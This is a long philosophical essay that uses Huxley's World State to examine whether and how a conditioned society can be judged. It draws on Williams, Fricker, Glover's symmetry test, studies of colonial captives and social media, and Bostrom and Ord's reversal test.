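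Counting the World State's two billion citizens as dissenters would not weaken this support much, because their approval all comes from one conditioning programme. But Mond could answer that other societies' agreement isn't fully independent either, since all human beings share an evolutionary history. The critic can accept this and claim only that the list holds for creatures with human needs, which Huxley's people seem to have. Their doctors give them a monthly Violent Passion Surrogate, a flood of adrenalin that replaces fear and rage, because they do not stay healthy without it. A list that human beings had agreed on would be much harder to apply to a species redesigned so thoroughly that it didn't need the surrogate.

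## Whether a judge can stand outside their own time

A critic who appeals to human needs judges as a human being, and no doubt as someone of a particular century too. Defenders of the World State can reply that everyone judges from some standpoint, that nobody can judge a very different society, or that all judgements of it are equally good. These claims are easily confused. The first is true, but neither of the others follows from it. Those two also conflict, because if nobody could judge the World State, there would be no judgements of it to be equally good.

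The idea that all judgements are equally good doesn't help Mond, because it makes a reader's horror at the World State as good a judgement as a Beta's approval. In *Interlude*, a chapter of *Morality* (1972), Williams called relativism "the anthropologist's heresy" and possibly the most absurd view that anyone had put forward in moral philosophy. He meant a popular version in which "right" just means "right for a given society", and it is therefore wrong to judge another society's values. The conclusion uses "wrong" to mean wrong for everyone, which the premise rules out. Anyone who says that outsiders ought not to condemn the World State because values are only local makes the same mistake.

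### Archimedes and Neurath

According to legend, Archimedes said he could move the earth if he had a place to stand. In ethics, an Archimedean point would be a position outside our values from which someone could assess them. The American philosopher John Rawls thought his theory of justice provided something like this for assessing social systems, regardless of what their members wanted. Glover understood the appeal of such a position, because we are glad that medieval people did not set the limits of our lives, and our descendants may find our outlook just as restrictive.

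But Glover could not see what would give a viewpoint outside all our concerns its authority. Religious believers have traditionally looked to God's view. Suppose they knew it and said that people should adopt it because God made them for a purpose. Glover imagined a king and queen who dislike children and have a son only to continue the royal line. The prince wants to be a psychoanalyst, and his parents object that they had him only so that he would be king. That gives him no reason to take the throne. Betas are in the same position, since Mond's engineers made them for a purpose too. If believers say instead that God's values are simply correct, they need a standard of correctness, and then something to support that standard. Glover suspected that judging from outside all our concerns does not even make sense.

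He thought we could still criticize our attitudes, and he compared ethics with science. Scientists revise theories to fit observations, but they sometimes reject an observation because a good theory gives them reason to think something distorted it. People can treat their moral reactions in the same way. Someone may feel horror at the thought of growing babies in bottles but gratitude for the incubator that saved her premature niece. She has to find a relevant difference between the two or change one of her reactions, and she may discover that her horror was only squeamishness.

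The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath compared people who revise their knowledge to sailors who must rebuild their boat at sea. The sailors may eventually replace every plank, but at each stage they need enough of the old boat to stay afloat. Glover, who first heard Williams apply this image to values, thought it suited them well. Nussbaum made one such change when she revised her list of capabilities.

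Critics of the World State therefore have to start from the values of their own time, but they can end up with different ones. Glover described our values as open-ended because they include a belief in trying to overcome our own biases and limitations. We also believe that people should create themselves and so contribute to the unplanned development of consciousness. Someone with these values would not try to fill the future with copies of herself. Glover admitted that the wish to be impartial is itself one of our values, and that a person who lacks it can ignore the exercise.

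Mond comes close to being such a person. In the novel he reads a biologist's paper that might persuade the upper castes that the purpose of life is to enlarge consciousness, not to maintain well-being. He thinks this is quite possibly true, but he forbids publication. In Neurath's terms, he has found a plank that may be rotten and won't let anyone test it. A critic can distrust the World State's values for that reason without claiming to stand outside all values, just as people distrust a drug company that hides its trials. Mond can answer that stability matters more than finding out, but then he cannot also claim that his citizens' agreement would survive an open inquiry.

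The British philosopher David Wiggins raised a different difficulty, about perspectives. Views of a table from the door and from the window fit together into one account of it, so he thought nobody should be comfortable calling a life worthwhile from the inside and futile from the outside, as if the two views could simply contradict each other. Glover replied that Sisyphus Mark Three and his critic may agree about every fact and differ only in what they care about. On this account the critic has reasons but has not discovered a moral fact, and many critics will want to claim more. Neurath's boat does not rule out moral facts, since the image came from the philosophy of science and people do not usually conclude from it that physics is only about physicists.

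### Societies too distant to judge

Williams thought that relativism contained some truth, and he called his own version the relativism of distance. The philosopher Miranda Fricker examines it in *The Relativism of Blame and Williams' Relativism of Distance* (2010). Williams distinguished two ways of encountering another society's outlook. In a real confrontation, the outlook is a real option for us, meaning that a group of us could adopt it in our actual circumstances without losing our grip on reality or deceiving ourselves on a large scale, and could make sense of the decision afterwards. In a notional confrontation, we could not do this. For example, nobody can now live as a Bronze Age chief or a medieval samurai.

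Williams thought that words like "good", "bad", "right" and "wrong" are out of place in notional confrontations. He said that we need not judge the samurai's values, and he did not call them right for the samurai, which would itself be a judgement. He pictured someone who makes such judgements as "Kant at the court of King Arthur", disapproving of its injustices, and asked what use this would be to anyone's ethical thought.

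Williams limited the idea in several ways. According to *Bernard Williams on the History of Ethical Views and Practices*, he meant it to apply only to fairly large systems of belief. He thought nearly all confrontations between living cultures are now real, because once two groups have met, they have to work out how to deal with each other. He also made an exception for social justice, partly because we can call a whole society unjust without asking whether anyone was to blame.

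Distance therefore does little to exempt Mond from moral criticism. The Savage is his contemporary, so their confrontation is real by Williams's standard. Readers know the World State only from a novel, but even if they consider it as remote as the Bronze Age, they can still call it unjust to breed Epsilons to operate lifts.

### When our choices could produce the society

Suppose a government is deciding whether to build the first hatchery. None of its members could become a Beta, because Betas are grown in bottles and taught in their sleep as children. By Williams's definition, the Betas' outlook is therefore not a real option for them. If that ruled out judgement, they could not judge the society they were about to create, which would be absurd.

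Williams's reasons for his view support the opposite conclusion here. He said that notional confrontations lack the relation to our concerns that gives appraisal its point, and that distance relativism applies to the past because we can no longer affect it. If the past were just another country, he added, we might have to wonder what to do about it. The government does have to decide what to do about the hatchery, and it cannot do so without comparing the two futures. Even tossing a coin would treat them as equally good.

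The need to choose therefore gives us a reason to appraise the Betas' life again, even though the choosers could not lead that life themselves. Williams's definition links having a reason to appraise a way of life with being able to live it, and in most of his examples the two do go together. We cannot join the samurai, and we cannot do anything about them. New technologies for shaping people separate the two, because they allow one generation to create a way of life that it could never enter.

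This argument applies only to people whose lives our decisions can affect. If today's decisions make almost no difference to how people will live in six hundred years, our opinion of those people may be as idle as our opinion of the samurai. We can still judge the next step, such as a law on embryo selection, because we can partly foresee its effects on our grandchildren.

### Judging without blaming

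Fricker thinks Williams's test is too strict. It would stop us judging even the Victorians, whom he never meant to exclude, because a group of us could not sincerely come to believe that women should not vote, or feel ashamed of showing an ankle. The test would also rule out judging many living societies. If Western liberals tried to adopt the moral outlook of a Yemeni village, she says, the attempt would be as artificial as reality television. She also asks why it should matter whether we could adopt a society's outlook. Someone who understands what people did, and what it meant to them, seems to have everything she needs to judge it. And if "unjust" can apply to the remote past, Fricker sees no reason why other moral words cannot.

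Gray (2024), in *Distance Relativism and the Limits of Moral Assessment*, defends Williams with a new reading of what he meant by an "outlook", and argues that Fricker's criticisms can be overcome. Fricker's question about conversion is still hard to answer. A doctor can tell that a medieval treatment harmed patients even though she could never sincerely practise medieval medicine. Williams is more persuasive when he argues that scolding the dead is pointless, and Fricker suggests that this thought may have motivated him.

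Fricker keeps that part of his view. Under what she calls the relativism of blame, we should not blame people for a wrong if their place in history or culture kept them from having the moral thought that would have stopped them. In her example, a schoolmaster who caned boys a few decades ago, when nearly everyone thought it proper discipline, did wrong but is not to blame. A colleague who saw that caning was brutal and carried on anyway is to blame, although fear of losing his job might make him less so. A schoolmaster who clings to the old view while a better one is spreading around him falls between these two. She thinks we should feel disappointed in him because he failed to use his moral imagination.

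These distinctions fit the World State well. A nurse who gives babies electric shocks is like the first schoolmaster, since everyone she knows learned the same lessons. Mond knows the case against his own system, so he has no such excuse. A critic can therefore call the conditioning wrong without calling two billion people wicked. This removes one motive for refusing to judge distant societies, the fear that judging them means looking down on everyone who lived in them.

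### Ethics from within

Williams and Fricker mostly discuss judges whose values stay fixed while they assess another society. Verbeek and the philosopher Olya Kudina study what happens when a technology changes the judges as well. In *Moral Hermeneutics and Technology* (2023), Kudina uses the term "value dynamism" to describe how technologies can reaffirm a value, shift its emphasis, challenge its usual definition or give it a new meaning. Glass office doors, for instance, lead people to expect openness at work and give privacy less weight, and employees learn to behave as though someone were watching.

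This makes an old problem worse. In 1980 David Collingridge pointed out that a technology is easiest to change when it is new, before anyone knows its effects, and that it is hard to change by the time they do. In 2019 Kudina and Verbeek proposed a moral version of this dilemma, which John Danaher discusses in *The Technological Mediation of Morality* (2021). By the time people know what a technology does, it may have changed the values they would use to assess it. For example, if a government waited for the first Betas to grow up before assessing the hatcheries, the assessors would include Betas, whose values the hatcheries had shaped.

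Kudina and Verbeek's response was "ethics from within", which means studying values as they change instead of measuring a technology against a fixed list. They tried it on Google Glass, spectacles with a camera and a small display, by studying what people meant by privacy in online comments about the device. They argued that people work out what privacy means partly by reacting to such a device, and do not just apply a definition they already have. Such comments are good evidence of what worries the people who write them, but not of how common a worry is or whether it is acceptable to film a stranger on a train.

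A technology that threatens a value does not always weaken it. Danaher notes that people have been declaring privacy dead for decades, while its defenders argue that online surveillance has made people care about it more. He also distinguishes "hard" impacts, such as damage to health, safety or the environment, from "soft" impacts on values and norms. Official assessments concentrate on hard impacts. The World State would do very well on such an assessment because its citizens are healthy and safe, so an approach that looks for soft impacts is an improvement.

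Whether ethics from within could condemn the World State depends on when someone uses it. A researcher working when the first hatcheries opened could record the objections of people who still wanted to be parents, before the word "mother" became obscene. In Mond's London she would hear almost no objections. Mond says that his government makes people hate solitude and arranges their lives so that they are hardly ever alone. A study there would find that most people think privacy is an odd thing to want, and a researcher who only followed values as they changed would report this as a large change in values.

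To call the change a loss, she would need to hold some value steady while she examined the others. Neurath's sailors likewise need some planks to stay in place while they replace others. Ethics from within can help judges see which of their values are changing and what is changing them, which they need to know, but it cannot determine which values they should keep.

### The verdict of descendants

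Feenberg appeals to the judgment of future generations. He notes that one economist valued asthma attacks at $25 each when calculating whether cleaner air was worth the cost. Feenberg expects that if society sets strict standards and replaces its polluting machines, our descendants will see the reform as a self-evident advance. He thinks they will no more consider bringing the old machines back to save money than parents in rich countries now consider sending their children to work in a factory. He recalls that the French revolutionary Saint-Just, while demanding the abolition of monarchy, asked what "cold posterity" would say about it.

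The World State's citizens would be just as unwilling to go back. When Mond describes family homes to a group of students, one boy turns pale and is nearly sick.

A judge can learn more from descendants' reasons than from their verdict. People with clean air could point to children who no longer struggle to breathe, which their ancestors would also have recognised as a gain. Mond's citizens could point to the end of war and hunger, which a critic should also accept as gains. But the citizens could not say whether these gains were worth what their society gave up, because only the Controllers know what that was.

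Feenberg's view also needs a way to decide whose interests count when a technology changes, as Doppelt argues in *What Sort of Ethics Does Technology Require?*. Feenberg argues that people who live with a technology acquire interests in how it works, and that technology becomes more democratic when they act on interests its designers ignored. Doppelt objects that some of these interests conflict and others deserve no support. For instance, workers might win safer machines without consulting other people who lose their jobs as a result.

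Doppelt compares two of Feenberg's examples. Disabled people campaigned for ramps, and users of the French Minitel network turned an information service into a way of sending messages. In both cases ordinary users changed a technology. But Doppelt thinks only the ramps made society more democratic, because they let a group that had suffered discrimination exercise the same rights as everyone else. He judges such changes by democratic equality, which covers people's rights, opportunities, resources and dignity as well as their power over decisions.

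Feenberg replied to Doppelt by appealing to what he called the humanistic tradition, which shares the perfectionists' aim of developing human capacities. He said people must draw on a historical tradition they belong to in order to distinguish capacities worth developing from tendencies such as racism. The tradition he meant includes democratic revolutions, the struggle against slavery and universal education, which showed that most people could take on responsibilities their rulers had thought beyond them. He thought nobody can offer a more absolute basis for judgment, including political philosophers who appeal to equality.

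Both standards condemn the World State as Huxley described it, Doppelt's for its castes and Feenberg's for its deliberate stunting of minds. But Mond also has a tradition. His calendar starts with Henry Ford's Model T, and in his history, wars and plagues ended when people accepted control. If drawing standards from a tradition were enough to justify them, Mond could justify his the same way.

Feenberg has an answer, because he describes his tradition as an unfinished history in which people still take part, while Mond's citizens take no part in theirs. Feenberg's earlier lecture, *Looking Backward, Looking Forward* (2000), describes Huxley's world as one that treats human beings as objects of technique, much like raw materials. It contrasts that world with a public that intervenes in technical decisions, as AIDS patients did when they changed how doctors ran drug trials. If descendants could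 have reversed a reform but chose to keep it, we have some reason to trust their approval. The World State's citizens never had that chance. This argument still assumes that it is good to let people decide, but Feenberg can defend that assumption with examples of what people have done when free to decide, while Mond has to keep such evidence locked up.

### Studying values that nobody holds yet

A judge who cannot step outside history can at least study how values might change. In *Axiological Futurism*, Danaher proposes a systematic field of research ("axiology" is the theory of what is good and bad) that could investigate how values are likely to change or how they should. He wants researchers to map the range of values that future societies might hold, and how they might come to hold them, so that people can plan for several possibilities, though he does not expect precise forecasts.

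Danaher thinks that most studies of the future assume great changes in technology but hardly any in values. Edward Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward* (1888), set in the year 2000, is an old example of the risk of this assumption. Feenberg points out in his lecture that Bellamy foresaw something very like radio, with music and sermons sent over the telephone line, but not mass audiences for advertising and political propaganda. Bellamy expected people to spend their leisure cultivating their individuality.

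Danaher argues that the research is worth doing whatever one believes about morality. People who think present values are mistaken can look for better ones, and those who think present values are correct have just as much reason to find out what might replace them, so that they can prevent it. Even if moral truths never change, people's awareness of them does. However, knowing which values might emerge would not be enough to show which to avoid, so anyone using the research to choose among them still needs values to choose by.

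One objection to the project is that we cannot imagine a moral outlook other than our own. Danaher accepts that people often resist stories that ask them to share a moral attitude they reject. But he points out that historians and anthropologists describe unfamiliar outlooks all the time without adopting them. A historian of science, for example, can work out what it was like to believe that the sun goes round the earth. Danaher adds that people may even be drawn to a new outlook by extending values they already have, for example by imagining what it would be like to care about all sentient creatures equally.

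In Huxley's novel, Helmholtz fails to take up the outlook of an earlier time when he laughs at *Romeo and Juliet*, but Mond succeeds. He understands why the Savage wants what Shakespeare's characters wanted, and he still prefers the World State. His choice may be wrong, but it does not come from an inability to see past his own time.

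## The verdict of people who have lived both ways

Mond knows the old way of life from books, but he has never lived it. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill held that people who have experienced two pleasures should judge between them. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he proposed that one pleasure is more desirable if all or almost all of these people clearly prefer it, and not because they feel they ought to. In his view, it is also much higher in quality if they would not give it up for any amount of the other, even knowing that it brings more discontent.

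Mill's test excludes preferences that come from a sense of duty, which makes Mond a doubtful judge even of his own career. He has been both a physicist and a ruler, and he chose to rule. But he admits that he sometimes misses science, and says he gave it up for the sake of other people's happiness.

### Giving one thing up for good

Glover liked Mill's idea but saw that it is hard to say who counts as a competent judge. Suppose a man tries Proust's novel and much prefers the autobiography of Lord Home, a former British prime minister. Proust's admirers will object that the man has not fully appreciated the novel. They may be right, but if only people who prefer Proust count as appreciating him, the test can only favour Proust.

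It is also unclear what counts as a decided preference. Glover imagined a house party of eminent philosophers whose host has stocked the shelves with Spinoza, Hume and Kant. The guests mostly read P. G. Wodehouse, John le Carré and a book on memory training. Even years of such choices would not show that Wodehouse offers a better pleasure than Spinoza. Glover therefore suggested asking which of the two they would keep if they had to give up the other altogether, and called this the elimination test. The philosophers might keep Spinoza even though they seldom read him.

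Glover treated the answers as evidence, not proof, and he accepted that everyday choices deserve some weight too. Hardly anyone in the World State could take the test, because the Controllers have locked up most of the alternatives to soma and the feelies.

### Moving in both directions

Whole ways of life are harder to compare than books. Glover considered a poor country where tribal farmers do not want to move to towns and work in factories. Economists may argue that the farmers will be glad of the change once they have had modern schools and medicine. If the farmers move and then say they prefer the town, they have lived both ways, but they may be trying not to seem backward, reluctant to admit a mistake, or making the best of things. If they say instead that they prefer the old life, that could be nostalgia, or a habit of thinking that whatever they don't have is better.

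Glover's symmetry test adds controls for biases that come from a person's present position. Using his example of Switzerland and Austria, it works like this:

1. Find people who have moved from Austria to Switzerland, and others who have moved from Switzerland to Austria.
2. Ask them all which country they would rather live in.
3. Count the two groups separately. If migrants tend to favour the country they live in now, or the one they left, this will push the groups in opposite directions.
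4. Look for biases that could push both groups the same way. In Glover's example, the newspapers and television are full of cheer in one country and full of gloom in the other.
5. If a solid majority of both groups prefer the same country, and no such bias explains it, treat this as evidence that life there is better. If the groups disagree, or neither has a clear view, draw no conclusion.

The table gives invented figures for two possible outcomes. Each figure is the share of a group who prefer Switzerland.

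| Group | Both groups prefer Switzerland | Each group prefers its present country |
|---|---|---|
| Moved to Switzerland | 85% | 95% |
| Moved to Austria | 80% | 5% |

When both groups prefer Switzerland, the people who live there may be making the best of things, and the people in Austria, who used to live in Switzerland, may be nostalgic. Neither explanation accounts for both groups' answers, but a real advantage of living in Switzerland would.

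When 95 per cent of each group prefer the country they are in, the figures could have more than one explanation. Perhaps nine in ten migrants come to favour any country they settle in, and the remaining tenth divide evenly between the two countries. Or perhaps people move to the country that suits their own tastes, and one in twenty choose badly. Either would produce exactly these figures, and neither implies that one country is better than the other.

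Counting the groups together would hide this. If 900 people had moved to Switzerland and only 100 to Austria, 860 of the 1,000 would prefer Switzerland. That majority would only reflect where most of them moved, even though it looks more decisive than the result in which both groups agree.

Even a clear pattern in these verdicts may need interpreting. Glover imagined a society whose members can perceive each other's thoughts and feelings. Newcomers might loathe it at first and later come to prefer it, either because they got over their embarrassment and became better judges or because they gave in to pressure to seem cheerful. People who grew up there might dislike our world because they never learned to enjoy relationships in which some things stay unsaid.

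### A test the World State cannot fail

The symmetry test would count against the World State only if people who live there, and have known another life, said they preferred the other life. But the World State adjusts people's preferences to favour their present position. If it accepted immigrants and could condition them as thoroughly as it conditions infants, nearly all of them would approve of it. At most, people who had left would disagree with them, and a disagreement between the two groups is inconclusive. Glover therefore conceded that the test can never count decisively against a society like the one Huxley describes.

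Mond might do even better than a draw. The novel has two characters who have spent years in one society and then lived in the other. Linda, a Beta, gets stranded on the reservation during a holiday. She longs for London, and when she returns she takes soma until it kills her. Her son John, the Savage, grows up expecting wonders of London but comes to loathe it. If Mond sent out a thousand Lindas and reconditioned a thousand Johns, both groups would probably vote for the World State, so it would pass by a simple count. Glover would answer that the result is good evidence only if nothing is known to have biased the judges, and conditioning is a very clear source of bias. But then the critic has to know how the preferences arose as well as what they are.

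The test also works only for two states of the same person, so it cannot compare one person's life with the life of someone else who might have existed instead. No Epsilon, for example, has also lived with an undamaged brain. Glover noted that questions about genetic engineering often involve comparing different possible people.

Sometimes the experiment would also be hard to justify. To find out what people raised without privacy of mind think of our world, someone would first have to raise them that way. That would be easier to defend if we already knew it did them no harm, but we would be running the experiment to find that out. Where the test gives no answer, Glover thought people would have to rely on their own values without this check.

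### Captives who would not go home

Benjamin Franklin reasoned in much the same way about colonists and Native Americans. In a 1753 letter to Peter Collinson, he wrote that a Native child brought up by colonists would leave them for good after a single visit to relatives. White captives taken young also soon grew disgusted with colonial life and escaped back to the woods, even though their friends had ransomed them and treated them tenderly. Since both groups came to prefer Native life, Franklin concluded that the preference was natural to human beings and not just to Native Americans.

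Franklin's reasoning was better than his evidence. He described only one captive, a man he remembered hearing about, who came home to a good estate, gave it to his younger brother and went back to the wilderness with a gun and a coat. Much of the letter is about poor relief, and Franklin used the story to show that people like ease and dislike work, not to recommend the life these people chose.

The letter also shows how hard it is to agree on competent judges. At a treaty meeting, colonial commissioners offered to educate half a dozen young men of the Six Nations, a confederacy of Native peoples, at their college. The Native leaders replied that earlier students had come home "absolutely good for nothing", unable to kill deer, catch beaver or surprise an enemy. They offered to take a dozen or two English children and make men of them. Each side judged education by the skills its own society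 valued.

Later historians often repeated Franklin's claim. Axtell (1975), in *The White Indians of Colonial America*, asked why captives so commonly chose their Native communities over their colonial families. He argued that the captors treated the captives as equals almost from the start. Food was scarce on the journey after capture, but captors shared it equally and gave the children soft moccasins for running.

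In 1980 the historians Vaughan and Richter, in *Crossing the Cultural Divide*, objected that Axtell had explained this pattern without testing whether it existed. They compiled the histories of 1,641 New Englanders whom French or Native forces captured between 1675 and 1763. At least 754 returned home, and 361 disappeared from the records. Another 229 refused to go back, but at least 202 of them stayed with French Canadians. Only 24 are known to have stayed with Native captors, and 28 more may have.

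The groups differed in size, but the proportions who stayed do not support the traditional story either. Among captives known to have spent the last part of their captivity with Native people, about 6 per cent certainly stayed, or 13 per cent if all the doubtful cases did. Among those who spent it with French Canadians outside prison, about 45 per cent stayed. If staying showed that a way of life was better, these figures would strongly favour French Canada over Native life. The figures cover only New England, so the pattern may have been different in Pennsylvania or further west.

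Staying and leaving are also unreliable signs of what captives wanted. Fewer than 4 per cent of the adults stayed, but negotiators exchanged or ransomed nearly 40 per cent of all adult captives, some of whom may have had little time to get used to another life. Almost 40 per cent of captives aged seven to fifteen stayed, as did 54 per cent of the girls in that age group. Most of these children would have remembered New England well enough to compare the two lives, but they were young enough for their new families to shape what they valued.

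Others went home because they had to. ExplorePAHistory's *The Return of Indian Captives, 1764* explains that British negotiators demanded the return of every captive, including those who did not want to leave. Many who had joined Native families, such as Mary Jemison, tried hard to avoid being returned.

The evidence about people who moved the other way is even thinner. Franklin thought Native children always left the colonists, but *New Englands First Fruits*, a promotional tract of 1643, claimed that Native children in English households could not bear to go back. Vaughan and Richter suspect that New England's colonists won more converts than Native communities did. Some converts joined the English for reasons that had little to do with liking English life. Squanto, who interpreted for the Plymouth colonists, had no community to return to, because disease had wiped it out while he was a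 captive abroad. Wequash, a Pequot, joined the English because watching them defeat his people had persuaded him that their God was dreadful and powerful.

Newcomers may also dislike how a society treats them rather than how its members live. According to *Crossing the Cultural Divide*, most New Englanders did not fully accept Native Americans who changed their allegiance. A convert who went home might have been content with colonial life if the colonists had let him share it. The Savage has a similar problem in London, where people treat him as an exhibit.

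These records therefore cannot show which society was better to live in. They show that some people came to prefer a life their parents dreaded for them, but Mond and his critics already agree that this can happen.

### Leaving Facebook alone

Social media is better suited to experiments. Researchers can choose people at random to leave a platform for a month, after which they can return, so the leavers are not just people it suited badly.

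Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, had Facebook users deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. These users spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news, but their political views were less polarised and they reported higher well-being. After the experiment, they used Facebook much less than before and put a lower money value on it.

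Living without Facebook therefore changed what people thought it was worth. They may have learned that they had overrated it, or they may have lost the habit. The experiment only moved people off Facebook, so it was half of a symmetry test. In a full test, long-standing non-users would also use Facebook for a while and then say which life they preferred.

Each participant gave up Facebook while most of their friends kept it, so their experience may have been quite different from living in a world without Facebook.

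### Leaving together

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues separated these two questions. In 2023 they asked American college students to put a value on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. Their main results come from 371 TikTok users, 235 Instagram users and some non-users of each.

The researchers gave students a reason to answer honestly. Each student made a series of choices that revealed the lowest payment they would accept to deactivate their account. A computer then generated an offer, and a student selected for the study would receive it only if it was above their minimum. A student who overstated their minimum would not raise the offer, and might miss a payment they would gladly have accepted.

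The students then considered a larger study, in which the researchers would ask all participating students at their university to deactivate. Finally, they chose whether everyone, including themselves, should leave at the same time. Students who wanted this could give up money to get it. The table shows users' average answers.

| What happens for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The user leaves alone | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
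| The user leaves after the researchers have asked the others to leave too | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| All participating students leave together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

Comparing three situations a student could be in explains the seemingly contradictory figures for TikTok. If a campus without TikTok is worth zero to the average user, using it along with everyone else is worth minus $24, because that user would pay $24 for nobody to use it. Quitting while everyone else stays is $55 worse, or minus $79. The student therefore keeps using TikTok to avoid being left out, while wishing that nobody used it. The same calculation for Instagram gives minus $6 for using it along with everyone else and minus $53 for quitting alone.

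Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap and compare it to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does what is best for them given what the others do, but everyone ends up worse off. This explanation fits the answers of non-users, who were willing to pay an average of $65 to have other students leave TikTok and $39 to have them leave Instagram. Among users who wished the platform did not exist, the most common reason for staying was fear of missing out.

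When the researchers ran the same experiment with navigation apps, users put a positive value on everyone having them, so the students were not just expressing a dislike of phones or technology companies. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report in *Product market traps in social media* that only 5 per cent of respondents would prefer a world without navigation apps.

The evidence of a trap is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram. Sixty per cent of TikTok users would pay for everyone on campus to leave the platform for a month, compared with 46 per cent of Instagram users, and the median Instagram user still put a small positive value on the platform. But 57 per cent of Instagram users said they would prefer to live in a world without the platform, compared with only 33 per cent of TikTok users. Some people may want a month's break on campus without wanting permanent abolition, or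 the reverse.

The sample may also have exaggerated the discontent. Only 57 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users agreed to take part, and the users most attached to a platform were probably the most likely to refuse. But 39 per cent of the Instagram users who refused said they would prefer a world without Instagram.

The more serious problem is that these students had not lived both ways. The researchers said they would run the campus-wide break only if they recruited more than two-thirds of the students at a university, and the break never took place. The students were therefore predicting how they would like a campus without TikTok, and people can predict such things badly, as healthy people do when they imagine being on dialysis. The Facebook experiment had the opposite weakness because its participants experienced the change, but alone. A better experiment would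 take whole campuses off a platform, introduce it at others that had never had it, and then question students at both.

### What use leaves out

When people choose a product, economists usually infer that its existence makes them better off. The students' answers undermine that inference. A student who opened TikTok every day and turned down $40 to stop would seem contented with it, but she might pay to be rid of it if everyone else gave it up too. Even the elimination test can miss this unless the question specifies whether other people will also give the thing up.

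A whole society can look contented for the same reason, because there are alternatives to its way of life that nobody can choose alone. In Huxley's novel, for example, Lenina tells her friend Fanny that she has not felt very keen on promiscuity lately. Fanny knows the feeling, but says that one has to make the effort. Both women may be keeping up their affairs partly because everyone else does. If a visitor asked Lenina whether she would stop on her own, she would probably say no, but she might say yes if he asked whether she would like everyone to stop. A Beta whose conditioning had worked perfectly would say no to both questions.

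## Testing the observer for attachment to the familiar

A reader who recoils from the World State may only be attached to the life she knows, as a Beta is to hers. We cannot use Glover's symmetry test to find out, because no reader has lived both kinds of life. Another approach is to reverse the question and see whether she can still defend her answer.

Status quo bias means inappropriately favouring an option because it keeps things as they are. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) cites a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. Researchers asked both groups to choose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with the reliable supply, 60.2 per cent chose what they already had, and 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, 58.3 per cent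 chose to keep their unreliable service, and only 5.8 per cent chose the reliable one.

The bias also appears in experiments. *Revisiting the status quo bias* (Xiao, Piara and colleagues, 2021) repeated parts of a 1988 study with more than 600 Americans. Describing an option as the existing arrangement made people more likely to choose it in decisions about budgets, investments and jobs, but had no clear effect on their choice of car colour.

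### The reversal test

Bostrom and his fellow Oxford philosopher Toby Ord suspected that this bias explained much of the opposition to human enhancement. Their main example is a medically safe way to raise everyone's intelligence, and their reversal test works like this:

1. Someone says that raising intelligence would have bad consequences overall, perhaps because people would get bored more easily or invent worse weapons.
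2. Ask whether lowering intelligence would be better.
3. If the answer is no, this person thinks the present level is better than the levels just above and below it. Bostrom and Ord call such a level a local optimum.
4. Ask why. Average intelligence could have settled at many levels, few of them local optima, so it would be a surprising coincidence if ours were one.
5. If the person has no good explanation, suspect status quo bias.

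A critic can pass at step 2 by favouring the opposite change. The American philosopher Michael Sandel objects that genetic enhancement would give parents too much control over what their children are like. He seems to think parents already have too much, so Bostrom and Ord allow that he may pass.

The President's Council on Bioethics, an American advisory body, nearly applied the test to itself in *Beyond Therapy*, a report with a foreword by Kass. After listing problems that much longer lives might bring, the Council wondered whether people already lived too long. It said it would not favour shorter lives and did not consider the present lifespan ideal, but it did not pursue the question. Bostrom and Ord reply that anyone who thinks both longer and shorter lives would be worse needs to justify the present length.

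There may be a good argument for keeping things as they are, since the burden of switching sometimes outweighs the benefits. The United States might be better off with metric units and still have reason not to switch. Bostrom and Ord accept the same reply from someone who opposes making everyone four inches taller, because builders and tailors would have to adjust and nobody would gain much. The reply is weaker against raising intelligence, since society would have to adjust only once and would keep the benefits.

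Risk can also justify keeping things as they are, but only if the expected losses outweigh the expected gains. Uncertainty alone is not enough, because a change may turn out better than anyone foresaw. Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of human beings, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe could not have foreseen literature or music.

A bolder reply is that the present level is the best. This is plausible for the size of the human heart relative to the body, because natural selection would have weeded out worse ratios. But the argument works only if our circumstances have stayed much the same, and if whatever helped our ancestors reproduce also makes our lives go well. A taste for sugar was useful when food was scarce but now makes people ill. Cruelty may have helped some of our ancestors spread their genes, but it has done great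 harm to human welfare.

### The double reversal test

Drawbacks and risks are hard to estimate, and status quo bias can distort the estimates. Bostrom and Ord devised a second test to avoid this problem. Suppose average intelligence is 100 on some scale. A poison that nobody can remove gets into the water supply and will lower the average to 90. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently adds 10 points. Nearly everyone would agree to use it and stay at 100.

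Many years later, the poison starts to disappear, and the average will rise to 110 unless somebody prevents it. Hardly anyone would add more poison to keep it at 100. But a society whose water was never poisoned would also have reached 110 by using the therapy. Someone who would refuse the therapy in ordinary times, yet would let the average rise after the poisoning, needs to explain why the two cases differ.

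The example separates two meanings of "the status quo", the present level and whatever happens if nobody interferes. It also takes account of most drawbacks and risks, since schools would have to adapt to cleverer children in either case. The test does not favour every change, since people might use growth hormone to stop average height from falling, then sensibly give it up once the cause of the fall had gone.

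### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known example of a contented life that most people say they would refuse. He imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, convinced that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in, because they want to do things and not just have the experience of doing them.

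Someone who rejects the experience machine only because it deceives people does not yet have an objection to Huxley's society, because the World State does not deceive its citizens in this way.

Glover altered the machine to see what else people might dislike about it. In his "dreamworld", a synchronizer links everyone's machines, so when you visit a friend in your dream, she experiences your visit in hers. In an open version, people remember entering and know where they are. Glover still found this world claustrophobic, partly because its scientists could never discover anything new about the universe outside.

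Glover then reversed the case. Suppose you learn that your present life is the dream. In reality you are one of thousands of people standing packed together on a Martian farm, where a farmer is rearing you for food. Martian laws against cruelty to animals require him to give you access to a dreamworld. Glover said he would want to know more before deciding, and would stay in the dream if reality was very bad.

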